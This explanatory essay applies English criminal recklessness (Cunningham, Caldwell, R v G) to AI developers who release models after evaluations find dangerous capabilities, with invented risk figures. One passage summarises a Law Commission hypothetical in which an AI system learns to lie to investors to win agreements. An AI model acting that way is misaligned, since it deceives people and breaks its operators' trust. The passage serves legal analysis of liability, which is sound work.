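# Subjective recklessness (R v Cunningham) and the release of AI models with known dangerous capabilities

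## Recklessness in English law and the decision to release a model

In English criminal law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk of harm and unreasonably take it. Lawyers call this subjective recklessness because it depends on what the accused had in mind. They also call it Cunningham recklessness, after a 1957 case about a stolen gas meter. The leading cases concern fires, broken property and assaults.

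The definition of recklessness might also cover some decisions to release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Before release, companies test a new model for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Sometimes the tests find one and the company releases the model anyway. It is unclear whether a criminal court would call this reckless, and there appears to be no reported prosecution of a developer on this basis. The law of recklessness is largely settled, but applying it to a model release means arguing by analogy from cases with very different facts.

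### R v Cunningham

Nobody seriously disputed the facts in *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), a Court of Criminal Appeal case. Cunningham was engaged, and after the wedding he was going to live in an empty house in Bradford that his future mother-in-law rented. He had been off work for three days and was short of money. He went down to the cellar, wrenched the gas meter off its pipes, took eight shillings from it and threw the meter away. He did not turn off the stop tap, which was within two feet of the meter, and a large volume of gas escaped. The house and the one next door had once been a single building, and only a wall of loosely cemented rubble separated their cellars. Gas seeped through the wall and partly asphyxiated an elderly neighbour, Sarah Wade, who was asleep in her bedroom.

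Cunningham pleaded guilty to stealing the meter and received six months in prison. His appeal concerned a separate charge under section 23 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which punishes anyone who "unlawfully and maliciously" causes another person to take a noxious thing so as to endanger their life. Coal gas is noxious, Mrs Wade had breathed it, and her life had been in danger. Tearing out the meter was plainly unlawful, so the remaining question was whether Cunningham had acted "maliciously".

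The trial judge, Oliver J, told the jury that the word meant "wicked", something a man "has no business to do and perfectly well knows it". The jury convicted. On appeal, Cunningham's barrister argued that malice required more than this, and the Court of Criminal Appeal agreed. It adopted a passage from a textbook, Kenny's *Outlines of Criminal Law*, under which malice means either an intention to do the particular kind of harm that was done, or recklessness about it. A person was reckless in this sense if he had foreseen that such harm might follow and had gone on to take the risk. Ill will towards the victim was unnecessary. (The wording may not have been Kenny's own. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, cites the legal scholar Jeremy Horder for the view that it was a misleading paraphrase by J. W. C. Turner.)

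Under that definition, the direction at trial was wrong. Stealing a gas meter is wicked, so a jury that followed Oliver J could convict Cunningham of endangering Mrs Wade simply because he stole the meter. The judge should have asked the jury whether Cunningham foresaw that removing the meter might injure someone and removed it anyway. The appeal judges quashed the conviction because they could not say that a correctly directed jury would "without doubt" have convicted. They did not decide that Cunningham lacked this foresight, and they thought there was a proper case for a jury to consider.

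Under *Cunningham*, showing that an AI company released a model out of greed, in haste or in breach of its own promises cannot substitute for foresight that somebody might get hurt. People may be right to criticise a release on those grounds, so it would be easy to repeat Oliver J's mistake.

### From Caldwell to R v G

Parliament later began to write "reckless" where older statutes had said "maliciously", starting with the Criminal Damage Act 1971. For a decade the courts gave "reckless" the meaning they had given "maliciously". In 1981 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Caldwell*. Caldwell had drunkenly set fire to a hotel with guests inside, and said it had not occurred to him that anyone's life might be in danger.

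Lord Diplock used the case to widen the definition. As Crosby sets it out, a person was now reckless if his act created an obvious risk of damage to property and he had either recognised some risk and carried on, or given the possibility no thought. Lawyers call the second alternative objective recklessness. A risk was obvious if it would have been obvious to an "ordinary prudent individual". Lord Diplock thought that failing to consider a risk was no less blameworthy than recognising it and going ahead. He also thought the distinction so fine that he doubted a jury could tell, beyond reasonable doubt, which state of mind a defendant had been in.

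Critics soon found a gap, because someone who had considered the matter and wrongly concluded that there was no risk fitted neither alternative. The courts kept this gap small. In *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* the defendant said he had dealt with the risk, but the appeal court held that he had only reduced it as far as he thought possible, so he had recognised that some remained. The more serious problem concerned people who could not have seen the risk. In *Elliott v C* (1983) a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it. Magistrates acquitted her, but a higher court held that they should not have, because a prudent adult would have recognised the risk.

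The House of Lords faced the same difficulty twenty years later in *R v G*. According to the Law Gazette's page of case reports, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop in the early hours, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings beside it and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. The judge, who had to follow *Caldwell*, told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them of arson.

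The House of Lords allowed their appeals in October 2003 and overruled *Caldwell*. Its main reason was the moral principle that conviction of a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind. A person who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination" but should not be punished for it. The House made an exception for people who fail to see a risk because they chose to get drunk or take drugs. It also held that Lord Diplock had misread the 1971 Act, because Parliament had wanted a more familiar word than "maliciously" and had not meant to change the state of mind that prosecutors must prove.

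Lord Bingham replaced the *Caldwell* test with a definition from the 1989 draft criminal code of the Law Commission, the body that proposes reforms to English law. Lady Justice Whipple recounted this in the Court of Appeal's *R v BCZ* (2025). The definition has two limbs. First, the person must be aware of a risk that some circumstance "exists or will exist", or that some result "will occur". How much the person must have foreseen is a separate question. Second, it must have been unreasonable to take the risk "in the circumstances known to him". A jury judges reasonableness by its own standards, but on the facts as the defendant knew them.

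For an AI developer, a model's ability to help someone culture a pathogen is a circumstance, and someone using it to hurt people is a result. The distinction has some legal weight because the courts have not settled whether the second limb of the recklessness test, unreasonableness, applies to both. In *BCZ*, a jury had convicted a father of child cruelty for pulling his four-year-old son's ear. His barrister argued that unreasonableness was part of the test for circumstances as well as results, while the prosecution said it applied only to results. The Court of Appeal left the point open because it had to quash the conviction on a simpler ground. Nobody had asked the jury, or the father, whether he was aware of a risk of causing unnecessary suffering. The conviction in *Cunningham* had been quashed for much the same reason 68 years earlier. The open point probably matters little to a developer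 whose alleged crime is harm to people, because that harm is a result.

Since the return to awareness, a jury must acquit someone who could and should have foreseen a risk but never thought about it. Crosby considered this too serious a drawback. A company that released an obviously dangerous model without testing it might have been reckless under *Caldwell*, but under *R v G* it would not be unless someone there was aware of the danger in some other way.

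### Where the test applies

*Cunningham* still governs the older offences that use the word "maliciously", several of which prosecutors charge every day. *R v G* was strictly a decision about section 1 of the Criminal Damage Act, but other courts soon extended it. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the guidance that judges use when directing juries, the *R v G* definition is likely to apply to every statutory offence of recklessness unless Parliament has explicitly provided otherwise. Subjective recklessness also applies to some common law offences. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 2003)*, which arose from a man's death on the floor of a police station while officers stood by, the Court of Appeal held that misconduct in public office required recklessness in the *Cunningham* sense.

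Lawyers also use the name *Cunningham* for the modern test, although the two formulas differ. The passage that the court adopted in 1957 requires that the defendant foresaw the risk and took it. Unlike the modern test, it does not require that taking the risk was unreasonable. The Judiciary of England and Wales say that malice does not seem to require this either. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, an Australian review that used English law as a comparison, likewise describes unreasonableness as a requirement of "many" English offences. A developer charged with an offence that uses the word "maliciously" might therefore be unable to argue in defence that the model's benefits justified the risk. No court has had to decide how far this applies to a defendant who can seriously claim to be doing something useful.

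Under either formula, recklessness is a fault element, meaning the state of mind that an offence requires. The prosecution must also prove the conduct element, which is the act, the circumstances and any result that the offence specifies. If the gas had drifted out of a cellar window instead of reaching Mrs Wade, Cunningham could not have been guilty under section 23, however clearly he had foreseen the danger to her. Similarly, an executive who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with a model commits no crime unless an offence covers what the executive did. Whether any offence does is a separate and harder question.

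Recklessness lies between intention and negligence. A person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, and a jury may also find intention if the result was virtually certain and the person realised it was. A developer releasing a model hardly ever intends an attack in this sense, since it does not want one and seldom thinks one virtually certain. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whatever the defendant foresaw, and it becomes gross negligence when the failure is bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. A person who sincerely believes there is no risk is not reckless, even if the belief is foolish, whereas only a reasonable mistake excuses negligence. But a jury need not accept that the belief was sincere, and the Judiciary of England and Wales advise that the less reasonable a claimed mistake is, the less likely a jury may be to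 believe that the defendant made it.

### How a developer decides to release a model

Practice varies between companies, but staff or outside specialists usually first run capability evaluations, which test whether and how well the model can do something dangerous. For hacking, they may have the model try to break into practice computer systems. For biology, the real task would be far too dangerous to attempt, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills and compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Evaluators often use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, to measure its underlying ability.

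They then test the safeguards, the measures that reduce the chance of a capability causing harm. These include training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Testers act as attackers and record how often they get past the safeguards. The residual risk is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place.

The company compares both sets of results with its safety framework, a published policy stating which capability levels require which safeguards. A safety team usually reports its findings and makes a recommendation, and an executive or a committee then approves, delays or narrows the release. The company also prepares a system card, a public report on the evaluations and safeguards. It may release the model to anyone who signs up or only to vetted customers. Some developers publish the model's weights,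 the numbers that make it work, and cannot take them back once other people have copies.

The order of these steps matters because the prosecution must prove that the defendant was reckless at the time of the alleged offence. A test result that reached the chief executive the day after approval does not show what the chief executive knew when approving. But most of the steps leave a dated document, and a developer may have spent weeks writing down what could go wrong, whereas Cunningham acted on impulse and left the court only a short statement to the police.

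### An invented case

This case and its figures are fictional. A developer gives people with no training in biology a harmless proxy for a dangerous biological task, and 10% of them succeed without the model, compared with 35% with it. The developer adds safeguards, which in testing stop 97% of attempts to get the dangerous help. The head of safety writes in an internal assessment that serious misuse "cannot be ruled out". A week later the chief executive approves general release.

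The first pair of figures measures the capability. The model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, to three and a half times what it was, but the task is a proxy, and success on it is some way short of a weapon. The 97% measures the safeguards, and it may be less reassuring than it sounds. Three attempts in every hundred get through, and a determined person can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, someone who made 23 attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50). Real attempts are not independent, because a developer may close the account after the third try, or an attacker may learn from each failure.

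The head of safety's sentence is the closest thing in the file to a statement of awareness, but "cannot be ruled out" is ambiguous. The writer may have taken the danger seriously, or may have been expressing the stock caution that a scientist would apply to almost any model. It is also unclear whether the chief executive read the assessment before approving the release, and whether anyone has since used the model to cause harm.

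## What the developer must have been aware of

Whether the chief executive in the invented case was aware of a risk depends partly on facts that nobody has yet established and partly on what the law counts as awareness. English judges have worked out much of the law in cases about a thrown pint of beer, a smashed telephone and a pedestrian who ran into a car. They have largely settled what kind of harm a defendant must foresee and how likely it must seem. They have had much less reason to consider a danger that the defendant learns about from a test score and that leads to harm only if a stranger decides to exploit it.

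### The kind of harm

Kenny's formula, which the court adopted in *Cunningham*, requires the defendant to have foreseen "the particular kind of harm" done. The courts have read this more loosely than its literal meaning, which might require prosecutors to prove that a developer had foreseen a particular disease, or injuries as grave as those that followed. *R v Mowatt*, a 1960s case about a beating in the street, concerned section 20 of the 1861 Act, which covers unlawfully and maliciously wounding someone or inflicting grievous (really serious) bodily harm. Lord Justice Diplock held that it was enough to foresee physical harm to somebody, even harm "of a minor character".

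The House of Lords, then the highest court, approved this in *R v Savage* (1991), which decided two appeals. Susan Savage had thrown a pint of beer over her husband's former girlfriend in a pub. The glass left her hand and broke, and a piece cut the woman's wrist. Philip Parmenter had injured the bones of his baby son's legs and forearm, and said he had not realised that the way he handled the child would hurt him. Neither section 20 conviction was upheld. Savage's judge had not asked the jury whether she had foreseen any physical harm. Parmenter's judge had quoted *Mowatt* but told the jury to ask whether he "should have foreseen" some harm, which most people would take to mean "ought to have foreseen".

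Lord Ackner explained in *Savage* that Kenny's "kind" of harm distinguishes harm to people from harm to property, regardless of severity. Two academics, Glanville Williams and J. C. Smith, had objected that nobody should be liable for a consequence unless they foresaw one in the same legal category. Lord Ackner replied that English law has no such general rule, and that a person can commit murder without foreseeing death. Trial lawyers still frame the question as *Mowatt* did. In *R v Atta-Dankwa*, an appeal about a driver who hit a woman with her car, the draft jury question was whether the driver knew she might cause "some injury, however minor" (Crimeline, 2018).

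A developer therefore need not have foreseen a catastrophe. An executive who expected, at worst, that somebody might use the model to make a few people ill would have foreseen enough for section 20, even if the attack maimed hundreds. The executive need not have had a particular attacker or victim in mind. But foreseeing a different kind of harm is not enough. A company would not have foreseen physical harm if it expected criminals to use its model to steal data and extort money but never considered that a hospital might lose its systems during an operation.

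What the developer must have foreseen also depends on the offence. Savage was ultimately convicted of assault occasioning actual bodily harm, which requires only the state of mind for an assault, not foresight of injury. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that in Victoria, Australia, recklessly causing serious injury requires foresight of serious injury. The executive who expected only mild illness would therefore have a defence in Victoria but not in England.

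### How large a risk

The risk the developer knew of can be small. In *Regina v Briggs (Note)*, a 1977 case about damage to a car, the Court of Appeal described a reckless man as someone who does a deliberate act "knowing that there is some risk of damage" and carries on. According to Crosby, Lord Diplock later complained that this description ignored risks so slight that even the most prudent person would feel justified in taking them. Under the second limb of the modern definition, a jury can decide that taking such a risk was reasonable. The Law Commission had already proposed a similar test in 1970, in a definition the Court of Appeal quoted in *BCZ*, which made reasonableness depend on "the degree and nature of the risk" that the defendant knew about.

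The definition of recklessness that Lord Bingham adopted in *R v G* does not describe the risk as obvious or significant, and the guidance for trial judges is that they need not qualify the word "risk" at all. A developer's barrister might still try to argue for a threshold, because Lord Bingham also wrote in that case that it is clearly blameworthy to take "an obvious and significant risk" of injuring someone. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* collects English judgments that describe the risk variously as "significant", "obvious", "likely" and "possible". Australia's federal criminal code requires more of prosecutors, who must prove awareness of "a substantial risk", according to the Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*. A developer that put the chance of serious misuse at one in a thousand might deny awareness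 of such a risk under that code, but in England it would probably have to concede awareness and argue that the risk was worth taking.

That argument may not be open to it under the older "maliciously" offences, although *R v Brady* (2006) is some help to developers. The LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, reports in *R v Philip Brady* (2006) that the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction for inflicting grievous bodily harm because the judge might not have made it clear enough that the test was not objective. The Victorian Law Reform Commission adds that the court applied the *R v G* definition, and that the Law Commission for England and Wales has since taken the view that section 20 also requires the risk-taking to be unreasonable. The guidance for judges still indicates that it does not. If the guidance is right, the rule would be hard to defend for any useful product, because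 a developer that foresaw a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise would have the fault element for section 20, whatever good the model did.

### Closing one's mind

Daryl Parker lost his temper, slammed a telephone handset down on its unit and broke it. He said he had not known there was a risk of damage. The Court of Appeal held in 1977 that, if so, he was "deliberately closing his mind to the obvious", and upheld his conviction. Two years later, in *R v Stephenson*, Lord Lane said more carefully that the defendant must at some point have been conscious of the risk, even if he had since "suppressed it or driven it out". Crosby points out that people cannot suppress a thought they never had, and suspects that Parker may never have thought about the telephone. On that view, the court upheld his conviction because he should have seen the risk, while claiming to apply a subjective test.

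The High Court's decision in *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006) raises the same suspicion. Mark Booth, who had been drinking and smoking cannabis, ran across a street in Pembroke without looking and collided with a car, causing £517 of damage. The magistrates found that he knew the risks and "deliberately closed his mind completely" to them. His barrister argued that they had in effect applied the old objective test, and that anyone crossing a road worries about being hurt and gives no thought to the car. The High Court rejected both arguments. It held that a person must realise a risk exists before they can close their mind to it, and that the magistrates could conclude that someone aware of a possible collision was also aware of the damage collisions do.

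Booth told the magistrates that he knew what he was doing, that he thought he could only make it across if he ran, and that he had not meant to cause any damage. This was not an admission that he had foreseen damage to a car, so the magistrates had to infer his foresight from the rest of the evidence, including his behaviour and their finding that he was sober enough to judge a crossing. *Stephenson* allows a jury to infer that a defendant saw a risk because it would have been obvious to anyone in his position. Obviousness may well persuade the jury, but it does not prove that he saw the risk. Judges cannot simply supply the inference themselves. In *BCZ* the prosecution argued that a jury would inevitably have found that the father knew he might make his son suffer. The Court of Appeal refused to assume this, because the father had never had the chance to answer the question "fair and square".

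A model release happens more slowly than the events in these cases. Diane Birch, one of the academics whom Crosby discusses, worried about people who act on the spur of the moment and have a flash of awareness too late to stop. A committee that decides at scheduled meetings rarely has that problem. In a company, it is more likely that somebody read a worrying result in March but was thinking about the launch event in April. It would be odd if an executive could lose awareness of a danger by being busy, and a dictum in *R v Murphy*, a reckless driving case, treats knowledge "stored in the brain and available if called upon" as knowledge all the same. Lord Diplock approved the dictum in *Caldwell*, but *Caldwell* is no longer law, so there is some doubt about the dictum's authority.

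Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Where an offence requires knowledge, English courts have long treated wilful blindness as equivalent to it. The doctrine matters less for recklessness, because a person who suspects a danger is already aware of a risk. An executive who cancels a biology evaluation for fear of the results has probably already met the awareness requirement, while one who cancels it to save money, without suspecting a danger, has not. In either case there would be no test results, and a jury would have to work out why the evaluation was cancelled.

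Expertise works against developers under a subjective test, because they cannot escape liability on the ground that an ordinary prudent person would have missed the danger they saw. Crosby reports J. C. Smith's point that a purely objective test lets off a specialist in that position. The risk that a language model might help somebody with a step in culturing a virus is not obvious to most people, but it may be very clear to the virologist who wrote the evaluation.

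### From capability to risk

Evaluations measure what a model can do. On its own, a capability harms nobody, and a prosecutor who wanted to show awareness of harm would have to prove that the decision-maker had accepted something like the following:

1. The model can give substantial help with a harmful task.
2. Some people who want that help will get access to the model.
3. The safeguards will sometimes fail to stop them.
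4. Someone may be hurt as a result.

Recklessness requires awareness only of a risk, so the decision-maker need only have thought that all of these four things were real possibilities, without being certain of any. A decision-maker who sincerely rejected one of them was not aware of the risk of harm, however obvious the other three were.

Developers who deny that a model has a dangerous capability usually point to differences between the test and the real task. A scientist may believe that written questions about virology are a poor guide to whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and so may see a high score without thinking the model dangerous. That belief is harder to maintain if the same scientist designed the test as a warning sign and wrote down in advance what score would be worrying.

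A company would find it difficult to deny knowing that an attacker might get access to its model when anyone can sign up, and close to impossible when it publishes the weights. A company that supplies forty vetted laboratories might honestly believe that no attacker will get access, at least until it learns that a password has been stolen.

Whether misuse would lead to injury is more open to honest disagreement. A would-be poisoner also needs materials, equipment, patience and nerve, and a developer may think that the model helps only with the easy part, or adds nothing to what a library offers. A developer who replies that a rival's model gives the same help has a weaker argument, because they accept that somebody may be hurt and dispute only whether the release made any difference or was unreasonable.

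*Booth* would help a prosecutor with this step only up to a point. The High Court treated damage as inherent in a collision because nothing else has to happen first. Injury is similarly inherent in a poisoning, but not in a test score, since another person must first choose to do harm and then succeed. An executive who expected users to succeed in making a weapon could hardly claim not to have thought of injuries, but one who knew only that the model had done well on a test might be able to claim this.

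The danger of a release is also easy to misjudge because a model may have millions of users, whereas Booth crossed the road once. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer believes ten people a year will seriously try to misuse its model, half of them will get past the safeguards, and one in a hundred of those will hurt somebody. Each of the ten then has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, which sounds negligible, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 5% a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). Subjective recklessness requires the developer to have been aware of a risk, and a developer who considered only the individual user might honestly have missed most of it.

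### Three findings that developers report

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework is good evidence that whoever read it believed the model had the capability. It may also be evidence that they considered how the capability could lead to injuries, since companies usually choose a threshold by imagining this, and people who know why the threshold is there have probably thought about it too. The developer's best reply is that it deliberately set the threshold low, as a signal to add safeguards, and never thought that a model just over it would endanger anyone.

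A statement that the developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may be just as damaging as a firmer one. A developer that does not know whether its model can help to make a weapon, but thinks it might, is aware of a risk that it can, and *R v G* requires no more than that for a circumstance. But the words may be only stock caution, and a jury would want to know why the developer used them. If two of five outside experts thought the model dangerous, or the score fell just inside the margin of error, the writer had a specific possibility in mind. If the same sentence appears in the company's assessments of every model, including much less capable ones, it is weak evidence that the company was aware of a risk.

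Suppose instead that three successive models score 8%, 15% and 24% on a test where the company's threshold is 30%. The third model is below the threshold, and its developer may sincerely believe it is safe, but the company set that threshold, and a court need not accept that the risk begins there. A score of 24% may reflect a danger that the company noticed and chose to tolerate. The upward trend is weak evidence that the developer was aware of a risk from the third model, unless staff expected users to get more out of it after release, with better prompts or extra training, than the evaluators had. It is much stronger evidence of awareness about a fourth model, because anyone who had seen the first three results would find it hard to claim that a higher score surprised them.

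### The Law Commission's example

The closest thing to official English guidance on AI and recklessness is a short passage in the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that proposes no reforms. It describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them. No human checks the messages. Recklessly making a false statement to induce someone to enter an agreement can be a crime under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, and the question is whether the company was reckless about the truth of the system's statements.

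The Law Commission thought this might be hard to prove. The company knew that the system was producing statements, but did not know of any particular one. Because the system was autonomous and adaptive, the company might not have foreseen that it would produce false ones, or might have thought this so unlikely that the risk seemed reasonable to take.

The point about particular statements is less persuasive than the others. It matters if the charge is that the company knew a statement was false, but recklessness requires only awareness that some statements might be false. Cunningham could likewise have been guilty without knowing that Mrs Wade was asleep next door. The lack of foresight is a real obstacle for prosecutors, and it would not help them much to say that everybody knows AI systems can misbehave. If that were enough, every company that used AI would count as aware of every risk,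 and the awareness requirement would exclude nobody.

Suppose that before launch the company ran 1,000 practice conversations and the system lied in 40 of them. The company can no longer say that it did not foresee lying. If it launches anyway, the question becomes whether launching was reasonable. Now suppose that it retrains the system, repeats the test and finds no lies. A manager might honestly conclude that the problem has gone, and someone who believes that is not reckless. A statistician who saw the same result could still be aware of a risk, because a system that lies in 0.3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing the test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over 100,000 real conversations, such a system would lie in about 300.

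A developer that has tested for dangerous capabilities is in a similar position, but the prosecution still has more to prove after a test reveals such a capability. The system in the investor example produces the false statement itself, whereas a person has to ask a model for help with a weapon and then use that help.

### Believing in the safeguards

Most developers who release a model with a known dangerous capability would say that they believed the safeguards were sufficient. An executive who believed that the safeguards had removed the danger altogether was not aware of a risk, but one who believed that they had made the danger small enough to accept was aware of the risk that remained. The defendant in *Shimmen* failed because he had recognised a remaining risk. That case used the *Caldwell* test, but its reasoning about what he had recognised applies equally to the modern test.

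A developer that recognised a risk was still aware of it even if it hoped the harm would not happen or believed the risk was small. In a passage of *Caldwell* that the House of Lords quoted in *Savage*, Lord Diplock accepted that even under *Cunningham* a man is guilty if the risk crossed his mind and he "trusted that good luck would prevent its happening". The same is true of a man who saw the risk but failed to appreciate how serious it was. A developer that underestimated the damage an attacker could do therefore still satisfies the awareness limb, provided it realised that somebody might get hurt.

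Crosby reports that Birch thought the distinction in *Shimmen* morally doubtful. It favours people who are confident that no precautions are necessary over those who see the danger and are trying their "incompetent best" to deal with it. Similarly, an AI company that measures how often its filters fail would find it much harder to deny awareness of the risk than one that assumes they work. But precautions also count in a developer's favour when a jury considers whether the release was reasonable, and a company that took none would have little to support its case.

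### The chief executive in the invented case

The head of safety in the invented case was probably aware of a risk. "Serious misuse" of a biological capability almost certainly means people getting hurt, and the head of safety knew that novices had done much better with the model and that 3% of attempts got past the safeguards. Those specific results make it difficult to read "cannot be ruled out" as a stock phrase. The head of safety could still say that the harmless proxy task was a long way from a weapon, and a jury might accept that as an honest opinion.

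But it was the chief executive who approved the release, and awareness is personal unless a rule of company law provides otherwise. If the chief executive read the assessment and took it seriously, a week's delay would make no difference. The 97% figure would not help the defence much either, since nobody who understood it could think that the safeguards always worked. The chief executive may, however, have been told only, in a one-line summary, that testing was complete and the safeguards were effective. Someone who believed that may not have been aware of any danger, and *R v G* would then require an acquittal, however careless it was not to ask for the full document. If the chief executive had told staff to send nothing longer than one line because the longer version was likely to be awkward, a jury could infer a suspicion of danger, which is enough.

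Awareness that comes after the release may also count. In its 2015 report *Reform of Offences Against the Person*, the Law Commission describes the case of Miller, who fell asleep while smoking, set fire to a mattress and did nothing to put it out when he woke up. A person who creates a danger without realising it can be liable for failing to act once they do realise. No court has applied this to software, but a chief executive who read the assessment a month late and left the model running would be in a similar position to Miller. If the company had published the weights, it might be able to do very little.

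## When taking a known risk is unreasonable

A developer that has tested its model thoroughly can rarely claim that it saw no risk in releasing it. Most disputes about a tested model would therefore concern whether it was unreasonable to take the risk, which is the second limb of the *R v G* definition.

The courts have said little about this limb because the defendants in the leading cases had little to weigh against the danger. Parker damaged a telephone in a temper, and Cunningham was stealing eight shillings. Williams, in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, saw "absolutely no social value" in what Cunningham did and concluded that awareness of even a very small risk would have been enough to convict him. An AI developer would be an unusual defendant because millions of people may find its product useful.

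### Whose judgement counts

Because the jury applies its own standards, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant realised the risk was unreasonable. Many people wrongly think it must, probably because of the words "in the circumstances known to him", which refer only to the facts. Crosby thought the definition could be read as requiring this proof, and worried that juries would then have to investigate the defendant's beliefs about reasonableness as well as about risk. She also cites the textbook writers Simester and Sullivan, who consider the defendant's opinion irrelevant and ask whether an ordinary and prudent person would have been willing to take the risk.

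Simester and Sullivan's view is much more plausible. Otherwise, indifference would give a defence to an executive who cared so little about strangers that any profit seemed worth a few deaths. In *Culpable Carelessness*, a doctoral thesis on Scots and English law, Stark (2011) proposes a statutory definition that would make the accused's opinion "relevant but not determinative". Under this definition, a chief executive's memo explaining why the benefits justified the risk might persuade a jury, but the jurors could also accept that the memo was sincere and still convict.

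Limiting the jury to the facts the defendant knew can help either side. If a bug had switched off the filters and nobody at the company had noticed, the jury would have to judge the release as though the filters were working. If outside testers had told the chief executive that they had beaten the filters in an afternoon, the jury would have to take that into account, even if the public did not know. Jurors should also disregard how things turned out, which would be hard at a trial held after thousands of deaths.

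### What a jury would weigh

In a passage that Crosby quotes, Smith and Hogan's textbook makes reasonableness depend on "the social value of the activity" relative to the probability and gravity of the harm. It does not specify how a jury should weigh these factors against each other. Williams met the same difficulty in defining "gross" negligence. He thought negligence might be gross because the possible harm is immense, because it is highly probable, or because of some combination of the two, but that it was impossible to say in what proportions. The weighing matters a great deal for a frontier model, which might combine a small probability with an enormous harm.

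Williams himself thought it generally unjustified to create even a small known risk for other people, and that a defendant whose conduct had some value should get only a little more latitude. He excluded the "statistical risks that surround us all in life" and counted only a risk that arose from particular features of the situation. A developer could use this exclusion to defend a model with no special capability, since any popular tool will occasionally help a criminal. The exclusion would be less useful to the developer in the invented case, because its evaluation had found that the model more than tripled novices' success at a task resembling weapons work, which is a particular feature of the situation.

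He also thought that nobody has a right to impose a foreseen risk on people who have not agreed to it, beyond the risks of ordinary life. The victims of an attack would not have agreed to the risk, and many of them might never have used the model. But Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, an essay on ethics rather than law, that a strict rule of consent would in effect give every person a veto. Such a rule would stop almost any large project. A jury could think worse of a company whose customers enjoy the benefits while strangers share the danger, without adopting either position.

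Precautions matter most when they are easy to take. Cunningham had only to turn off a tap, so if he did foresee the danger, leaving the gas running was hardly reasonable. A developer may be able to delay the release while it improves the safeguards, start with a small number of users, or supply only vetted customers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses such staged and structured access alongside ordinary release and publication of the weights. When a safer option exists, the developer has to justify the extra risk of a wide, immediate release by the extra benefits of releasing that way, not by the model's overall benefits.

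Further testing can be a precaution too. Williams thought it could be reasonable for a trader to deal in goods that the trader knows may have evaded customs duty, particularly if the trader had no reasonable means of finding out. By analogy, a developer that could have settled a doubt with two more weeks of testing is in a worse position than one that had run every useful test it knew of.

### The invented case in numbers

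Suppose the model in the invented case attracts 50 million users, and one in a million of them makes one serious attempt each year to get help with a biological weapon, for a total of 50 attempts. The safeguards fail 3% of the time, so an average of 1.5 attempts a year get through. If one in 1,000 of those leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the chance of an attack is about 0.15% a year. The expected number of deaths is 15 a year, although in almost all years nobody would die.

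The developer could reduce the risk by improving the safeguards until they fail only 0.3% of the time, or by restricting the model to 10,000 vetted users.

| Release | Serious attempts a year | Attempts that get through | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 3% failure rate | 50 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 15 |
| General, 0.3% failure rate | 50 | 0.15 | 0.015% | 1.5 |
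| Vetted users, 3% failure rate | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00003% | 0.003 |
| Vetted users, plus one attacker a year with a stolen account | about 1 | 0.03 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

The vetted release looks almost perfectly safe in the third row only because the calculation assumes that attackers are as rare among vetted users as among the public and that no attacker steals a password. Even with one stolen account a year, the vetted release is 50 times safer than general release. If the company had seen these figures and could have added the better safeguards within a few weeks, a prosecutor would have a strong argument that releasing the model without them was unreasonable.

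The company can count its users and measure how often the safeguards fail in tests, but real attackers may be more skilled or more persistent than the testers. If each of the 50 attackers made 23 independent tries instead of one, about 25 would get through, and the expected deaths would rise from 15 to about 250.

Nobody can measure the remaining inputs well. Before release, the company cannot directly count the users who will attempt something terrible, and afterwards it sees only those it catches. The one-in-1,000 figure is little more than a guess, because no record of such attacks exists to calculate it from, and the death toll is no more certain. If the number of attempts and the one-in-1,000 figure could each be ten times too high or too low, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1,500.

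Multiplying the figures together may also be the wrong way to judge the risk. Häggström calculates that a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average. He takes this very seriously but won't condemn a release on that basis alone, because philosophers and decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms. His reason for hesitating is weaker in the invented case, where the yearly chance is 1,500 times larger.

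He also warns that a risk that looks tolerable when taken once may not be when many developers take it repeatedly. If ten companies each ran a model like the invented one for ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 14% (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14). A trial would normally concern one company's release, and it is hard to say how much of this combined risk a jury should attribute to that release.

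Häggström wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must make the jury sure that taking the risk was unreasonable, so uncertainty about the inputs to that judgement will often help the defence. But if a company knows it cannot put an upper limit on the danger, a jury may think that was a good reason to wait.

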